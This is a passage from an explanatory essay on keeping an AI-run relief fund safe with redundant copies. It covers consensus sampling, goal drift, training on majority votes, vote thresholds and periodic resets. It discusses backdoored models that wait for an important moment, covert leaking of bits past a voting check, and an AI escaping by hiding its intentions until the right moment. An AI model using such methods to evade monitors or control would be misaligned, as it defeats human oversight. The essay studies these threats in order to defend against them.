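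Someone still has to replace broken machines, and whoever can change the list can decide the outcome of votes. The founders might require two people from different organizations to approve each change. Douceur also warns that a system can depend on an authority without its designers noticing. For example, some networks identified computers by their internet addresses, which worked only as long as the organizations that assigned addresses made them hard to obtain in bulk. The fund would have a similar weakness if its cloud provider automatically issued a valid key to every new copy.

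Certification can prove that seven votes came from seven machines, but not that the votes were independent. If all the machines run the same weights and those weights contain a hidden aim, all seven votes will be valid and serve that aim, as if one participant had registered seven times.

### Refusing to answer when models disagree

Kalai's consensus sampling, which compares the probabilities that several models give to the same text, can limit what a faulty model does even if it behaves well until the most important moment. The operator chooses a number *s* of models that it hopes are safe, out of *k* in total, and a maximum number of rounds *R*. Each round works like this:

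1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it write an output.
2. Find the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and accept the output with that probability.

If the program rejects every output for *R* rounds, it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose the fund uses three models to write letters and hopes that two are safe. The models have a 1%, 2% and 3% chance of writing a particular ordinary letter. The two lowest probabilities average 1.5% and all three average 2%, so the program accepts the letter 75% of the time, which is 1.5 divided by 2. If someone has tampered with the third model so that half the time it writes a letter containing a hidden instruction, and the other two would each write that letter once in a billion times, the program accepts it about six times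 in a billion.

The chance that a round returns a particular output is the chance that a model writes it times the chance that the program accepts it. This product equals the average of the *s* lowest probabilities that the models give that output, which can't be higher than the average for the safe models. So over *R* rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. This bound holds separately for every prompt, so a faulty model gains nothing by waiting for an important prompt.

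It also holds without anyone defining or recognizing an unsafe output. Kalai and his co-authors tested this with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images where people couldn't see it. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round and in none with four. But the attack was simple, and the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed unusually well.

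Different models may rarely write the same thing, in which case the program will nearly always abstain. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of the two models' probabilities for that output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. That is 35% for 10 rounds and about 1% for 44, but with 44 rounds the bound on the risk is 44 times the safe models' average risk.

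If the fund used copies of one model, they would overlap completely, but a hidden aim in that model would make all of them unsafe and the guarantee worthless. Models from different companies are less likely to share an aim, but they may overlap too little to produce a letter. The method is better suited to short answers, such as a decision on whether to approve a payment.

The protection also weakens with repeated use. A faulty model can pass on at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of hidden information in each answer, or four bits if *R* is 15. Each card number in the experiment took 67 bits, so a model could in principle leak one over 17 answers.

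A later method in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) abstains less often. If it rejects every output, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected outputs that scored better. This could be useful for a chatbot, but the fund can usually hold a payment and ask a person, so it has less reason to accept an output that failed the test.

### When one AI outgrows the others

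Voting works only if the AIs that lose a vote can't ignore it. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models many AIs that try to stop any one of them that gets out of control. Each AI has a level of capability and some probability of turning against people. An AI that turns escapes if its capability at least equals the combined strength of the others.

If the others can't cooperate, only the most capable AI can escape. Adding more AIs then doesn't help, because one of them is always the most capable. It makes things worse if more capable AIs are more likely to defect, since the best AI in a larger group tends to be more capable.

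If the others cooperate perfectly, their strength is the sum of their capabilities. The model also covers cases in between. When *M* AIs work together, their combined strength is

*a* × *M*⁻ᶜ × (the sum of their capabilities).

Here *c* measures how difficult cooperating is, from 0 for perfect cooperation to 1 for none, and *a* is below 1 if escaping is easier than stopping an escape. According to the post, escaping is probably easier, partly because an AI can hide its intentions until the best moment to act.

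Suppose there are seven equally capable AIs, and *c* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.37, which are typical values in the post. If one goes rogue, the other six have a combined strength of 0.37 × 6^0.5, or about 0.9 times its capability, so it escapes. With ten AIs, the other nine have about 1.1 times its capability and can stop it.

The post then simulates many possible values of *a* and *c*, where each AI has, on average, about a 5% chance of turning. It assumes that every improvement multiplies an AI's capability, so small differences grow over time. Early on, the chance of an escape is 15% or less in 95% of the simulated cases with ten AIs, and almost always below 1% with 200. In that simulation, the most capable of 200 AIs is typically about 15 times as capable as the median one.

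In a later period, the gap is typically a factor of about 5,000, and the chance of an escape is often above 10% even with 200 AIs. The post concludes that redundancy is useful at first but may quickly become less useful.

The exact numbers depend on guesses about *a*, *c* and the chance of turning. The model also assumes that each AI turns independently, and the post leaves open what happens if several turn together. Turning together may be the most important case for copies with the same weights, because a shared flaw could turn all of them and leave none to stop the others.

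Copies with fixed weights share the same flaws but remain about equally capable. Copies that keep learning also start with the same flaws, and they could become unequal in capability while still sharing those flaws.

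## Can voting hold a goal steady while the copies keep learning?

An AI that runs a relief fund for decades has to keep learning, because rents rise and the state introduces new benefits. Forethought points out that error correction protects stored data and keeps programs running correctly, but doesn't prevent changes that arise when an AI processes data correctly. For example, if a copy revises its idea of hardship after reading ten thousand applications, nothing has malfunctioned, so a checksum will find no error.

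If an AI's goal is mixed in with the rest of its thinking, anything it learns might shift the goal a little. A goal can also change when the concepts in it change, even if nobody edits its text. The fund exists for "residents", and if many people start living in the town for only half the year, a copy may change its idea of who counts as a resident.

Forethought says such drift might be very rare, since designers could leave out some of the things that change people's goals, such as hunger, aging and social pressure. But it also says it can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

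### What does Forethought propose?

The simplest remedy is to have several very similar AIs do the same task, so that if one drifts by chance, the others outvote it. For open-ended tasks, one or a few AIs suggest plans, and the majority approves any it believes are safe, even if they aren't the best.

For difficult or important decisions, the institution could store its goal as a mind, such as an AI that has spent a long time discussing unusual cases with the founders. It would start several fresh copies of this AI and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. When judging the family with a valuable house and an unpaid heating bill, one copy might read about the house first and another about the bill. Forethought treats a verdict that changes with the order as a sign of drift. The copies can then compare their views and suggest how to brief further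 copies.

Less-informed copies can also check more-informed ones. For example, a copy that has handled cases for a year explains a decision to a newer copy, which objects if the decision breaks a rule it would never want broken. The newer copy has seen less that might have changed its goal, but it knows less about the case. Forethought warns that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible by leaving something out, so the newer copy should object only when it is very confident.

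If the copies still disagree, the institution can choose an imperfect option that is definitely not catastrophic. The fund might make a small emergency payment and hold the rest. An institution very afraid of drift could also keep its AIs away from any argument that causes trouble, or even stop investigating philosophical questions.

### What should the operator restore a drifted copy to?

Suppose the operator checks the fund's seven copies once a month, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of drifting each month. The formula for random errors gives about a 3 in 10 million chance that at least four drift in the same month. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each month that something makes all seven drift together, such as a persuasive essay they all read. Shared drift is then about 300 times as likely as a majority drifting by coincidence. Over fifty years, the chance of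 at least one shared drift is about 6%, compared with about 0.02% for a coincidental majority. Adding copies reduces only the risk of coincidental drift.

The damage depends on how the operator repairs the copies. The operator can replace any copy that disagrees with the majority with a duplicate of one that agrees. This keeps what the copies have learned and works well if only one or two have drifted. But suppose the essay persuades five copies and the other two still hold the founders' goal. The voter flags those two as faulty, and the operator overwrites them with copies that prefer medical research. All seven now agree, so later checks find nothing wrong.

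The operator could instead restart every copy each month from a stored original that the founders approved. If a shared cause makes the copies drift, the drift lasts at most a month unless the same cause affects the fresh copies too. Over fifty years, repairing copies from the current majority would leave the fund with a drifted goal for about 18 months on average, compared with about two days for monthly restarts. The 18-month average comes from a small chance of losing the goal permanently.

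The operator has to restart all seven copies from the stored original, or compare each one with a fresh copy of it. Replacing only the copies that lose a vote isn't enough. If five of the seven have drifted, the two that lose are the ones that kept the original goal, so replacing them changes little.

This comparison can also reveal slow drift. Suppose the fund helps households with incomes below $20,000, and all seven copies raise that limit by 1% a month. They agree at every check, but after ten years the limit is about $66,000. A fresh copy of the original would notice the difference immediately, although it might need to know how much prices had risen.

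### Can a fresh copy inherit drift?

Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, had proposed regular replacement much earlier, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). That paper imagines organizations staffed by software copies of human minds. Each copy would work for a short period, and then a fresh copy from the same saved state would replace it before its values could change.

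But the records that a fresh copy needs could pass on the old copy's drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), using AI agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The agents had instructions to maximize profit, but stakeholders and others sent messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) had reported some drift in every agent tested in the same simulation.

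The newer models did much better. Over 30 steps, every model tested except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the profit goal with almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. The new model could see both the original instructions and the old agent's history. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, generally moved further away from it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

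Some models identified the correct goal but didn't fully act on it. In a related test, they invested new money for profit but kept the environmental stocks that the previous agent had bought. Menon and colleagues ran each version of the simulation only ten times. The models date from 2025, so current ones may resist better.

Still, restoring the weights and instructions may not restore the goal. If the operator restarts all seven copies with the same log, the log could make them all drift together. The operator could remove the old copies' reasoning from the log and keep only the facts, such as incomes, bills and payments. But past payments also form a pattern, and *Evaluating Goal Drift* found evidence that agents become more likely to follow patterns as their context grows.

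### What happens when copies train on their own majority?

Copies can also learn through further training, which changes their weights. In test-time reinforcement learning, for example, a model answers each question many times, and the training program rewards the answers that match the most common one. The reward therefore depends only on the model's current majority answer.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual mathematics problems while three small models trained this way. The models became less accurate on 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before.

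Average accuracy still rose, mostly because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. On 500 problems, Llama-3.2-3B's average rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though it became less accurate on 54% of them. On the problems it ended up getting wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training, but almost none by the final third. The model rarely recovered on these problems. The stronger Qwen3-4B became less accurate on only 0.8% of the same 500 problems.

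*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains why chance can have such a lasting effect. If two answers are almost equally common at the start, a few random samples can decide which one the program rewards. The reward makes that answer more common, so it is more likely to win the next vote. In one simulation, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time. In experiments with language models, Hwang and colleagues continued training on 1,792 questions after one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer ever overtook it.

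In ordinary voting, a random error affects one decision, but if the copies train on the result, the error can end up in the weights, where every future copy will share it.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a more favorable account. Each training step combines many questions, and in large batches a question's own contribution makes up less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Errors from wrong votes largely cancel out if they are unrelated. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the training step still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

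Wilson and colleagues also deliberately reversed some of the correct labels. Reversing up to 30% of them at random didn't alter the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a single rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones destroyed it.

These results can be consistent with Lin and colleagues' because Wilson and colleagues mainly examined single training steps on large, varied batches, while Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on fixed sets of problems. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may build up when a program returns to the same questions. The relief fund also sees similar cases every month, and a habit such as favoring persistent applicants would push many of its decisions in the same direction. Training on the majority's decisions would then strengthen the habit.

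### Can copies recognize each other's good answers?

AI systems that combine many agents can be less reliable than a single agent. If ten agents each go wrong 1% of the time, and any one can spoil the result, the result is bad nearly 10% of the time. Reliability amplification is a proposal to reverse this by having agents judge one another's suggestions.

Three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it approves of, and a program picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent is faulty with a small probability ε, the chance that two or more are faulty is about 3ε². A single faulty agent is a more common problem, with a probability of about 3ε.

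If the two sound agents can't tell which proposal is bad, the group picks it a third of the time, so the failure rate is still about ε. If they reduce the chance of picking it to one in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3ε. For agents that are faulty 1% of the time, that is about 0.3%, and repeating the process could reduce it further. If the sound agents always reject the bad proposal, the rate is about 0.03%, as with ordinary majority voting.

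Voting is easier in ordinary redundant computation because all the working units should produce the same answer, whereas here several answers may be good. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one at random. If agents that chose good answers can't recognize other good answers, the vote can't identify the bad one, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%.

The agents also need similar abilities. A faulty agent that is much more capable than the others can propose actions whose flaws they don't notice, or sway their choice between two good proposals. Arguing and criticizing also leaves the agents less time for the original problem.

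Voting on a series of decisions is harder still. Suppose three copies each propose a different five-year plan for housing families, and the vote picks one. If only the copy that wrote the plan understands it, the other two can't take over when that copy fails. The copies would need a shared plan that any of them could continue.

Reliability amplification is meant for agents that occasionally fail whatever the question is, not for questions that most of them get wrong.

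### How many votes should an action need?

Requiring more votes blocks more bad actions, but also more good ones. Suppose each of the fund's copies wrongly approves 10% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed out of 7 | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
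| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

If any copy can act alone, over half of the bad proposals pass, even though each copy judges nine out of ten proposals correctly. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each member of a group can act on their own judgment, the group acts too often, even if everyone wants the best for it.

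Unanimity has the opposite problem, because the most doubtful copy decides, and one copy that has drifted can block every payment. Kalai and his co-authors note a similar weakness in consensus sampling. At its most cautious working setting, *s* = 1, a single hostile model can make it abstain every time.

The best number of votes to require depends on how common bad proposals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one proposal in 100 is bad, requiring five votes instead of four is worthwhile only if passing a bad proposal does at least 900 times as much harm as blocking a good one. For a sixth vote, the ratio must be about 70,000. This supports requiring more votes for an edit to the founders' text than for a heating bill.

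These figures apply to copies whose errors are independent. If one bad proposal in 10,000 misleads all seven copies at once, a sixth vote helps much less than it does in the table, and a seventh hardly helps.

It also matters whether acting or doing nothing is safer. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* describes this choice for industrial shutdown systems, where acting means stopping the process. If either of two contacts can stop it, a dangerous failure to shut down is much less likely. If both must agree, there are fewer false alarms but twice the risk of a dangerous failure. Many systems use three units and require two to agree.

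The fund could use different rules for different actions. Forethought suggests that even a few testers who suspect an AI has drifted should be able to trigger a reset of both the AI and its testers. At the fund, one or two votes might be enough for a reset, because restoring the stored original doesn't change the goal. A drifted copy could abuse the rule to interrupt work and erase what the others had learned, but it couldn't spread its own goal that way.

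### What if the dissenting copy is right?

Suppose the founders' text promises help to "residents", and the original AI takes this to mean people with an address in the town. After reading many applications, one copy concludes that people sleeping in the town's shelter are residents too. The founders might well have agreed if asked. But the other six copies outvote this copy, and the operator resets it at the end of the month.

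If each copy has a 1% chance of reaching this conclusion in any month, independently of the others, at least four will reach it in the same month about once every 240,000 years. The probability is the same for random drift, and the vote doesn't show whether a copy reached the conclusion or drifted at random. Comparing the copy with the stored original doesn't show this either, because the copy differs from the original in both cases.

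Kalai and his co-authors accept a similar drawback in consensus sampling. It may discard a better answer that only one model would give, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one." They give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency adopted. It seemed the most elegant and well-designed option, but years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had put a backdoor in it.

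Forethought raises the objection that its own proposals could prevent all kinds of change in values, including changes from reflection and learning that many people would hopefully want. Shulman observes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a workforce of regularly replaced copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable arrangements could become permanent, worries that error correction would make a bad AI-run regime more stable than any human one. Even in North Korea, each new leader has brought some variation. The group's proposals include adding random noise to an AI's weights, restarting it regularly, and designing it to accept correction.

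Noise in one copy would do little in a system that votes, because the other copies would outvote it. Noise in every copy could change the outcome, but it would probably make them all worse at their jobs. A restart helps only if the earlier goal was better or if the restart gives someone else a chance to step in. If the problem is in the founders' text, it comes back with each restart.

A more promising approach, which Forethought also mentions, is to let the goal change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The fund's operator could keep restarting the copies every month but let the town's residents vote to amend the stored original. Before each restart, the copies could send their disagreements to a committee of residents. If new copies kept raising the same point about the shelter, the committee would see a pattern that separate monthly votes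 wouldn't reveal. The committee would still have to judge the argument, because a flaw in the weights could also make every new copy raise the same objection.

Forethought also cautions that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if done to human minds, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. If they do, an institution built this way could be a moral catastrophe. Forethought leaves the question open but suggests that it may be possible to design AIs that such treatment wouldn't harm.

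Shulman suggested that copied human minds might consent to deletion because they cared more about a shared cause or didn't see the loss of one copy as death. But he expected organizations to select minds with these views and use training to strengthen them. Such consent would be weak evidence that deletion doesn't harm the copies.
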